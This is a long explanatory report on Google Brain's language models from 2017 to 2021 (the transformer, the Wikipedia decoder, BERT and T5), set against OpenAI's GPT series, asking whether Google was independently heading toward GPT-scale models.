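# Google Brain's large language models, 2017 to 2021: was Google heading toward GPT-scale models without OpenAI?

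## What would it mean for Google to be heading toward GPT-scale models on its own?

Google Brain was a Google research team that worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large collections of numbers. Between 2017 and 2021, its members and other Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and used it to build BERT, T5, Meena, GShard, Switch Transformer and LaMDA. In the same years OpenAI, a much smaller laboratory in San Francisco, used the transformer to build the GPT series. GPT-3, released in May 2020, could attempt a new language task when given a few examples in its input. Google had published nothing like that, even though it had invented the transformer and made its own chips for training neural networks.

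Whether Google would have built GPT-scale models without OpenAI is a question about a history that didn't happen. It is easy to answer a different question by accident, usually whether Google could have afforded to build them.

### The laboratories

Google had two AI laboratories in this period. Google Brain started in California in 2011, and DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind ran its own research programme until the two merged in 2023. The Google models named above came from Brain and neighbouring teams, so DeepMind's choices are only weak evidence of what Brain was planning.

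OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit working for humanity as a whole, with no need to make money. Its funders had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google Brain.

The announcement did not mention Google, but the founders did in private. In an email to Elon Musk that May, Sam Altman had proposed the idea and written that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had hoped OpenAI would counter Google's dominance. He repeated this in July 2026 and added that the plan had backfired and sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI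 two months earlier, so he is not a neutral source. He was also talking about AI as a whole, so his comments are weak evidence of what Google would have done with language models.

### Language models and their vocabulary

A language model is trained to predict text, usually the next token given the ones before it. A token is a word or part of a word, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To produce a paragraph, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

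A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The line y = ax + b has two, a and b, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 would be perfect prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5 on one standard collection of text. Scores are only comparable on the same text, so GPT-1's score of 18.4 on a collection of unpublished books doesn't make it a better model than GPT-3.

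Researchers had two ways to adapt such a model to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Both begin with pre-training, in which the model trains on a great deal of general text. In the first, fine-tuning, researchers then train the model further on labelled reviews, which changes its parameters. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

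With few-shot prompting, the researcher pastes a few labelled reviews into the model's input, adds an unlabelled one at the end and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters don't change, so one model can serve everybody, including people with tasks its makers never thought of. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also describes the zero-shot case, where the input holds no examples, and notes that skipping the extra training saves computation.

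Transformers also come in different types. In an encoder-decoder, one part reads the whole input and another writes the output. This suits translation from German, where the verb may come at the end of the sentence but is needed earlier in the English. A decoder-only transformer continues text from left to right. The GPT models are all decoder-only.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture of experts is a sparse alternative that contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Google's GShard had about 600 billion parameters, but *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 0.25 percent of them were active on any token. That is about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2. Comparing GShard with GPT-3, a dense model, by total parameters is therefore close to meaningless.

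### What training costs, and what it buys

Training compute is a better yardstick. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and for a dense decoder-only model there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, so 4 more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the sum is

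6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule ignores attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention typically used under 10 percent of total compute in the models they compared. The rule also needs adjusting for other designs. In an encoder-decoder, each token passes through only about half of the parameters, so the factor of 6 becomes 3. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count.

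What does the compute buy? In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI's answer. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. Such a regularity is a scaling law. For model size, with enough data, theirs was

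loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Five percent per doubling sounds like a poor return. But GPT-3 is almost seven doublings larger than GPT-2, and over that distance the formula gives a loss about 30 percent lower.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a lab with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more data. GPT-3 fits that pattern, with sixteen times as many parameters as Google's T5 but less than a third as many training tokens. T5 had 11 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. The scaling law, which came from OpenAI, therefore favored models like GPT-3 over models like T5.

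A scaling law is a local empirical fit whose slope can differ from one setting to another, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. It also predicts only loss, and lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder belief that making existing models much larger is enough to produce broad new abilities. Few researchers held it in 2020, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that argued for it after GPT-3 appeared. Even the essay's author had earlier suspected that returns were starting to diminish, partly because of how Google's T5 and Meena had performed. That is one observer's impression, but it comes from someone who wanted scaling to work. Google's results up to early 2020 were evidently not enough by themselves to justify a model of GPT-3's size.

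### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 with about 117 million parameters. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues took Google's transformer, kept only the decoder and pre-trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task and beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tasks. The novelty was that one pre-trained transformer, with very little alteration, could outperform systems designed for single tasks. Radford and colleagues also looked at what the model could do without fine-tuning, but it was not yet a model for prompting.

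GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, both more than ten times the figures for GPT-1. OpenAI's aim had also changed. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) emphasised that GPT-2 could summarise, translate and answer questions with no task-specific training, "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". It did these tasks badly, scoring 4 percent on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, but OpenAI guessed that more compute and data would help.

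OpenAI also withheld the full model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full one after nine months, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Brown and colleagues tested the guess with GPT-3. They kept nearly the same design and trained eight sizes, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest was ten times bigger than any earlier dense language model. With few-shot prompting, it scored 71.2 percent on TriviaQA, against 60.5 percent for the best fine-tuned version of T5 in their comparison. On Natural Questions it scored 29.9 percent, behind T5's 36.6. A bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but they found that this made little difference on most tests.

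The way GPT-3 got its scores was more novel than the scores themselves. OpenAI had not trained it for any of these tasks, and the benefit of adding examples to the prompt tended to grow with model size. A lab that only fine-tuned its models could have missed that.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. It sold access to the model over the internet.

The table puts the two companies' models in order of first publication or announcement.

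| Model | Date | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 0.21 billion | Machine translation |
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 0.12 billion | Language tasks, after fine-tuning |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 0.34 billion | Understanding text, after fine-tuning |
| Mesh TensorFlow models (Google) | November 2018 | up to 5 billion | Showing that software could split one model over many chips |
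| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | General text prediction, used by prompting |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | Many language tasks in one format, after fine-tuning |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Open-ended conversation |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | General text prediction, used by prompting |
| GShard (Google) | June 2020 | about 600 billion, sparse | Translation from 100 languages into English |
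| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | about 1.6 trillion, sparse | Cheaper pre-training at a very large size |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | 137 billion | Open-ended conversation |

### Four tests

In this report, a "GPT-scale" model is a dense general language model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) and usable by prompting. Whether Google was heading toward such models without OpenAI breaks into four questions, with different evidence for each.

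The easiest condition to check is whether Google had the means, because training compute can be compared from records. Google needed enough chips for a GPT-scale run and software that could spread one dense model across them. Its largest run before GPT-3's release, Meena, used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, according to figures from Patterson and colleagues. But having the means shows very little on its own, since a company can use its machines for other work, as Google did when it trained GShard for translation.

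The aim criterion concerns what the people in charge of those machines wanted. To meet it, Google needed a plan for a general next-token model that people would use by prompting. A large model built for another purpose doesn't count, and neither does a small general model that nobody meant to enlarge. OpenAI had this aim by February 2019. It was already prompting GPT-2, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, and it expected more compute and data to improve the results.

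Independence is harder to establish, because it depends on why Google did what it did. Publication dates can mislead here. GShard's paper came out a month after GPT-3's, but Patterson and colleagues date its training run to April 2020, a month before GPT-3 was public. A Google model from 2021 that resembles GPT-3 shows that Google could build one and had come to want one, but not that it would have done so without OpenAI, because by then everyone at Google could read about GPT-3's results. Only plans or results from before GPT-3 became public, or good testimony about them, can show that Google would have built such models unprompted. OpenAI may also have changed when Google built them without changing whether it would.

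The last test is whether anyone outside Google would have been able to use the model. A lab can pass the other three tests and keep the model to itself, which from outside looks much like never having built it. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows that building a model and releasing it are separate decisions, even at a lab that had promised to share its work. An unreleased Google model would still count as reaching GPT scale in a history of research, but it would hardly count in a history of what the public could use or what rival companies felt they had to answer.

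## What did the transformer change, and was it built for language models?

Google had language models long before the transformer. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, described one from 2007 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It was an n-gram model, a table of how often each sequence of words occurs. Google's translation software used its counts of five-word sequences in 2 trillion words of text. Dean helped cut the time to translate a sentence from 12 hours to about a tenth of a second.

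Noam Shazeer, who had built Google's spelling corrector in 2001, said in the same interview that he never expected n-gram models to become artificial intelligence, but that he saw neural language models differently. Predicting the next word struck him as "the best problem in the world", because it is simple to state and the web supplies almost unlimited training text. He was speaking with eighteen years of hindsight, but he did act on the belief at the time, co-writing all three of the Google papers most relevant here, from 2016, 2017 and 2018.

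### The 2016 language model

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a public collection of text for comparing language models. A standard n-gram model scored a perplexity of 67.6 on it. By early 2016 the best single model had reached 51.3. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered that to 30.0 with a single model, and to 23.7 by averaging the predictions of several models.

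Their best single model had about a billion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-1 would have two years later. But about 820 million of those parameters were in the final step, which chose the next word from a vocabulary of nearly 800,000.

Still, these researchers cared about size. They titled one part of their results "Size Matters" and reported that their best models were the largest that would fit in a chip's memory. They wrote that a very good model of human language "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". OpenAI later took a similar position. The two groups knew each other, and the Google team thanked OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever for his help.

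They had less GPT-like uses in mind for such a model. They mentioned that language models pick up knowledge from their training text, and that a model trained on film subtitles could answer basic questions about people and the colors of objects. But they mainly argued that better language models would improve other systems, such as speech recognition and translation. The benchmark's sentences are in random order, so a model couldn't learn from it how one sentence leads to the next. The samples are fluent and a little odd, and one includes the claim that "coffee and cacao products can do no harm on the body".

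### Why recurrent networks train slowly

The 2016 models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network goes through a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory, which it updates after each word. It can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth.

This wastes modern chips, which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Shazeer explained the problem in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview from after GPT-3's release. To multiply one word's numbers by a table of parameters, a chip has to fetch the whole table from memory, which takes 99 percent of the time. Engineers can process many texts side by side so that each fetch serves all of them, but then the intermediate results fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the texts.

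Recurrent networks also have difficulty relating words that are far apart. In *Transformer*, Google's public announcement of the design, Uszkoreit (2017) gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine what "bank" means. The more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it.

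Self-attention lets the model compare every token directly with every other token, all at the same time, instead of processing them one after another. During training the whole text is already available, so the model can learn to predict every token in it at once. Generating new text is still slow, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. This hardly matters for ordinary sentences. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues put the work in a self-attention layer at roughly n² × d, for n tokens with d numbers each, against n × d² in a recurrent layer. With 50 tokens and 512 numbers per token, self-attention needs about a tenth as much work.

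### Attention on three tokens

The formula at the center of the transformer is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each token enters the layer as a list of numbers, or vector. The model multiplies that vector by three tables of learned parameters to get three more vectors, called the query, key and value. How closely one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first token takes. Q, K and V are all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of each query and key.

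In an example with invented numbers, the three tokens are "the river bank", d is 4, and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 2, 0). To score a token, the model multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry and adds up the results. The key for "river" is (1, 0, 1, 0), so its score is 2×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 4.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
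| river | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here the three powers are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so "river" gets a weight of 7.39/11.11 = 0.67.

The output for "bank" is the weighted average of the values:

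0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0.5, 0.5) ≈ (0.79, 0.12)

If the first number stood for waterside and the second for finance, "bank" started with equal amounts of both meanings and has now taken in mostly the waterside one. In a real model the numbers have no such labels, and training determines what they represent.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Each score is a sum of d products, so scores tend to grow with d. When they are large, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes to the parameters then have almost no effect on the output, which makes it hard for training to improve them. Even in this small example, "river" would get a weight of 0.87 without the division.

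A model that predicts the next token must also be prevented from using that token as input. When a decoder computes the new vector for "river", it sets the score for the later word "bank" to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. This step, called masking, lets a model train on every position of a text at once.

### The rest of the machine

A word may relate to one word by grammar and to another by meaning, and a single weighted average per token captures this only crudely. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned tables, and joins the results. The standard 2017 model had eight heads, each working with 64 numbers per token, for 512 in all. In Vaswani and colleagues' tests, models with one head or 32 did clearly worse than the model with eight.

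Attention by itself also does not account for word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens, so attention makes the same comparisons in both. The transformer therefore adds to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues made these patterns from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They also tried having the model learn the patterns, with nearly identical results, but kept the waves because they hoped these would help the model handle texts longer than any in its training.

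After attention comes a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the list back to 512. It holds about two-thirds of the parameters in each encoder layer. The model adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector, so the steps don't have to copy existing information forward. It then repeats the whole procedure in the next layer. The 2017 model had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder.

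Almost all of this is multiplication of large tables of numbers, which suits the chips that Google and other companies were buying or building. It also means that engineers can make a transformer bigger by adding layers or widening the vectors, without changing the design.

### A translation paper

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer to translate. They trained it on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. They scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's, on a scale up to 100. The larger of their two main models, with 213 million parameters, scored 28.4 on English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. On English to French it scored 41.8 according to the abstract and the results table, though the body of the paper gives 41.0.

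The small amount of computation used in training was more startling. The larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI researchers used. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that this took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The best earlier English-French system, a combination of several models, had used about fifty times as much computation and scored slightly lower.

GPT-3 later used about 13,000 times as much compute as that larger transformer. But Brain had already used more compute on a pure language model than on the transformer's translation runs. The 2016 model trained for three weeks on 32 older GPUs. By the method Vaswani and colleagues used, that comes to roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, nine times their figure for the larger transformer.

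"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) discusses model size only briefly. In its table of variations, a model with 36 million parameters scored 23.7 on an English-to-German development test, and one with 213 million scored 26.4. The paper includes the comment that, "as expected, bigger models are better", but it doesn't fit a curve to the scores or discuss how far the improvement would go.

"Attention Is All You Need" mentions language modelling in its opening paragraph as one of the problems that recurrent networks dominated, but none of its experiments trained a general language model. The only test outside translation was parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, where the transformer beat all but one of the earlier systems with hardly any adjustment. The team planned to try images, audio and video, handle longer inputs and generate output less sequentially, but did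 not list a large model of general text among its plans.

A translation model is already close to a language model. Its decoder predicts each token from the ones before it, with the foreign sentence as an extra input, and without that input it is a language model. Google's *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* announced the Tensor2Tensor software in June 2017 and listed One Billion Word, a language-modeling dataset, among the datasets supplied. Anyone who downloaded the software therefore had most of what they needed to try training a language model.

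### What the inventors thought they had

"Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. According to a July 2023 column in The Japan Times, the invention began at a lunch at Google's headquarters, where researchers were discussing how to make computers generate text more efficiently. Five months of experiments followed. Shazeer says he overheard colleagues in a hallway who wanted to replace LSTMs with attention, and answered "Heck yeah!" He joined them for computational reasons, namely the slow memory and the idle chips.

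The team knew they had a general-purpose design. In August 2017, Uszkoreit wrote that they were very excited about the transformer's potential and had already started applying it to images and video. The same columnist's judgement that the team did not realize the magnitude of what they had found was made after ChatGPT and needs some care.

The case for GPT rests almost entirely on the expectation that one trained transformer will be useful for nearly everything. Shazeer, the person on the team who cared most about language modelling, or at least the one who has talked about it most, had not expected this. He told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, in which one expensive pre-training run serves all sorts of problems. He said this "really kicked off with BERT", which came out more than a year after the transformer.

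Shazeer also told Patel that attention was "in the air" by 2017, though some group still had to do the work. If he is right, the transformer would probably have appeared somewhere before long. This matters less for the question of Google's own direction, since Google did invent the transformer, and did so before any GPT model existed to prompt the idea. The influence at this stage ran from Google to OpenAI. Advisor Perspectives (2023) wrote that the inventors had spent years watching other people apply their ideas, with the most exciting results coming from outside Google's headquarters.

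### The transformer that wrote Wikipedia

Google researchers took some of those ideas further than the 2017 paper did. In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) dropped the transformer's encoder and kept only the decoder in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. Their team at Google Brain included Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, two of the transformer's inventors.

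"Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences" (2018) describes an attempt to build software that could write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title and source material. The sources were the pages the article cited and the top Google results for its headings, with copies of the article removed. For a typical article, the search results alone ran to about 49,000 words, far more than any transformer of the time could take in. So a simple word-matching program first ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the title, and only the top ones went to the transformer. About 1.9 million articles served as training examples.

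The encoder-decoder worked best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source text and failed to learn at all with 2,000. To handle longer inputs, Liu and colleagues joined the source text and the finished article into one sequence, with a special marker between them, and trained a decoder to predict every token from the ones before it. In their words, it was "trained as a standard language model". They suspected that the encoder and decoder had each been learning English separately, which is wasteful when input and output are in the same language.

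The decoder alone could learn from up to 4,000 tokens at a time before the chip ran out of memory. To reach 11,000, the team alternated two kinds of attention that used less memory. One compared tokens only within blocks of 256, and the other covered the whole text but merged neighboring keys and values.

They judged the results partly by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real Wikipedia text.

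| Model | Source tokens | Loss (lower is better) | ROUGE-L (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Transformer decoder only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder only, cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
| The same, with a mixture-of-experts layer | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The plain decoder predicted text better than the encoder-decoder but scored slightly worse on ROUGE-L, even though it was given eight times as much source material. The clear gains came with the more efficient attention and the mixture of experts, a sparse layer that Shazeer and others had introduced in 2017. So the experiment is good evidence that a decoder handles long inputs better, but weaker evidence that it is the better design in general.

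Human raters also scored 25 passages from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated five qualities of the writing, including grammar, focus and structure, but did not rate accuracy. The best decoder averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 on these qualities, while the recurrent model got between 2.1 and 3.4.

As a side experiment, a Google Brain team trained a model to write entire articles from only a title. They gave it "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, and sampled three articles. The first described a chart-topping album, and the second described a 1965 event co-hosted by Mel Brooks. The third began by describing a film released in 2010, then turned into repeated nonsense about "dakhandles blood lines". A related model that was also given source documents got the subject right but repeated itself.

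A year before OpenAI showed GPT-2, Google Brain had a decoder-only transformer that could take a few typed words and continue them for up to 4,000 tokens in the right format. Its text was fluent but partly made up, as GPT output can be. *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)*, a popular guide to how GPT-2 works, treats this Wikipedia decoder as an early transformer language model.

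Google had therefore arrived at GPT's basic design without OpenAI's help. The plain decoder was small. Its published dimensions imply roughly 40 million parameters, about a third of GPT-1's. Memory was the only obstacle to a larger one, and Brain had more hardware than this project used.

Liu and colleagues trained their Wikipedia models on one task, using one kind of document, and tested them on that task. They did not try the trained models on other tasks, which OpenAI did with GPT-1. They named better selection of source paragraphs and longer inputs as the most valuable next steps.

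Liu and colleagues also found an ability they had not trained for. Some of their models added people's names in other scripts, such as an Indian politician's name in Hindi. The spellings were often correct and often absent from the real article, though one Armenian artist's name was wrongly given in Hindi script too. The researchers called the ability "an unexpected side-effect", noted that they had not evaluated it systematically, and went on to the next experiment. A year later, OpenAI built its presentation of GPT-2 around skills that the model had not been specifically trained for.

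## Why did BERT and T5 take a different form from GPT?

Nine months after the Wikipedia decoder, Google published BERT, which keeps the transformer's encoder and drops its decoder. It therefore processes a whole text at once but has no component for generating new text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed the model for fine-tuning. They argued that GPT-1's left-to-right reading was a handicap in fine-tuning, especially for tasks like finding the answer to a question in a passage.

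In Uszkoreit's sentence about arriving at the bank after crossing the river, the clue to the meaning of "bank" comes after the word, so BERT's vector for "bank" can reflect it but GPT-1's can't.

### Filling in blanks

A model that reads in both directions can't learn by predicting the next word, because the next word is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid some of the words. They picked 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the surrounding text.

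The BERT paper uses the example "my dog is hairy", where "hairy" is the word chosen for prediction. In 80 percent of cases, the program replaced the chosen word with a mask token, which stands for a blank. In 10 percent it substituted a random word, which could give "my dog is apple", and in the remaining 10 percent it left the sentence unchanged. The model had to predict "hairy" in every case. Blanks never occur in fine-tuning, so the last two cases were meant to prepare the model for text without them. This precaution made little difference on one test, where BERT scored 84.2 with the mixture and 84.3 with blanks alone.

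A missing word is easier to predict from the words on both sides of it than from the preceding words alone. After "she poured the", the next word could be "wine" or "concrete", but if "into her coffee" follows the blank, the missing word is probably "milk".

BERT's drawback is that it learns from only 15 percent of the tokens on each pass, while GPT learns from all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT took slightly longer to converge but overtook a left-to-right model in accuracy almost immediately.

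BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another. Half of its training pairs were consecutive sentences, and the other half were random pairings, such as a sentence about a man going to the store followed by one about penguins.

The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and trained for four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. The smaller version used 16 chips and had 110 million parameters, to match GPT-1 for comparison. Both trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, repeated about 40 times. Adapting the finished model to a new task took at most an hour on a single cloud TPU.

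### What reading both ways gained

GLUE is a collection of language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. On GLUE's public leaderboard, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. On SQuAD, where a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, a single BERT model scored 91.8 and people scored 91.2.

BERT had more training text than GPT-1, so these scores don't show how much reading in both directions helped. To measure that, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of the smaller BERT on the same text and compared it with a two-way version, leaving out the sentence-pair exercise in both. The two-way model scored 87.9 on SQuAD, against 77.8 for the left-to-right model. On a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing, it scored 86.5 against 77.5. On film reviews, it led by only half a point.

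Devlin and colleagues also tested model size. Going from 3 layers to 24 raised the score on the news-sentence test from 79.8 to 87.8, even though it had only 3,600 labelled examples. They believed they were the first to show convincingly that "scaling to extreme model sizes", by which they meant 340 million parameters, helps on tasks with very little labelled data.

### BERT in Search

A year later Google put BERT into Search, its main product. Abril (2019) reported on 25 October 2019, in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, that the change started with English searches in the United States. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten of those, according to The Next Web. Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of Search, called it "the biggest leap forward in the past five years", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter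 so queries don't have to*.

Google's example, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Welcome BERT*, was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The word "to" indicates that the traveler is going from Brazil to the United States. A system that only matches important words could easily return advice for Americans visiting Brazil.

BERT suited this work well because the web pages already exist, and a search engine mostly needs to judge which of them answer the query. Google also used BERT for featured snippets, the short extracts shown above the ordinary results. Choosing an extract is much like the SQuAD task and doesn't require the model to write anything.

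BERT would have been bad at writing text. An encoder returns exactly as many tokens as it receives, as Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* A programmer could put a blank at the end of a text, have BERT fill it, and repeat, but BERT trained mostly on blanks with text on both sides. It would also have to recalculate every word's vector after each addition, whereas a decoder can reuse its earlier results.

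Researchers have since built models that write by filling in masks, but even the improved designs in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) need roughly 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute as left-to-right models.

### T5: every task as text

T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) appeared in the same month as the Search announcement and, unlike BERT, could generate text. Two members of its team, Noam Shazeer and Peter Liu, knew the GPT design well because they had worked on the Wikipedia decoder.

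*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5 should write "Das ist gut." Given the statements "I hate pigeons" and "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", it should write "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first. When rating how similar two sentences are, it should write the score as text, such as "2.6".

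The instruction at the start works differently from a GPT prompt, though the two look alike. T5 learned what each instruction meant from labelled examples of the task. Raffel and colleagues found that the exact wording made little difference, so the instruction essentially just identified the task.

The T5 paper set out to compare the many existing methods fairly, not to invent a new one. It started from a standard model and changed one thing at a time. The shared text format made this possible because the researchers could train and score every model in the same way.

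### The web corpus

The team made its training text, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They threw out most of it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and dropped pages containing a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code, or any word on a list of obscenities. About 750 gigabytes of English remained, almost twenty times the size of GPT-2's training text.

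The filtering helped, since a model trained on the unfiltered text, which was eight times as large, did worse on every benchmark. Models trained on smaller collections sometimes beat the one trained on C4. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia and books scored 73.2 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, compared with 71.4 for C4. But a long training run would have to repeat a small collection many times. Repeating the same text 64 times did little harm in these tests, while repeating it 1,024 times cut the SuperGLUE score to 64.8.

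### Span corruption

T5's pre-training resembled BERT's, except that one gap could cover several tokens and the model had to write out what was missing. This is called span corruption. Take the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." If the program removes "for inviting" and "last", the encoder receives

Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week.

and the decoder has to write

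(gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end)

The training exercise for the final version of T5 removed 15 percent of the tokens, in stretches that averaged three. The model produced only the missing words rather than the whole sentence, which kept the outputs short and reduced the computation needed for training. Most variations of the exercise worked about equally well.

### The comparison that GPT lost

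Raffel and colleagues also compared an encoder-decoder with models that had a single stack of layers. To keep the compute about equal, they gave the encoder-decoder about 220 million parameters and the single-stack models about 110 million. One single-stack model was an ordinary left-to-right decoder. Another, called a prefix language model, could process its whole input in both directions before generating text.

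They pre-trained each design either to fill gaps or to predict the text that comes next, and then fine-tuned it.

| Design | Pre-training | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Prefix language model | Filling gaps | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Left-to-right decoder | Filling gaps | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next tokens | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
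| Prefix language model | Next tokens | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Left-to-right decoder | Next tokens | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

The last row is GPT's approach, and it scores 27 points lower on SQuAD than the encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps. Anyone at Google who wanted to build a huge left-to-right decoder in late 2019 would have had to explain why this result didn't rule it out.

Most of the difference comes from how the models read their input. The prefix language model also has a single stack, yet it comes close to the encoder-decoder and slightly beats it when both are trained to predict the next token. So the experiment supports reading the whole input in both directions more strongly than it supports having a separate encoder.

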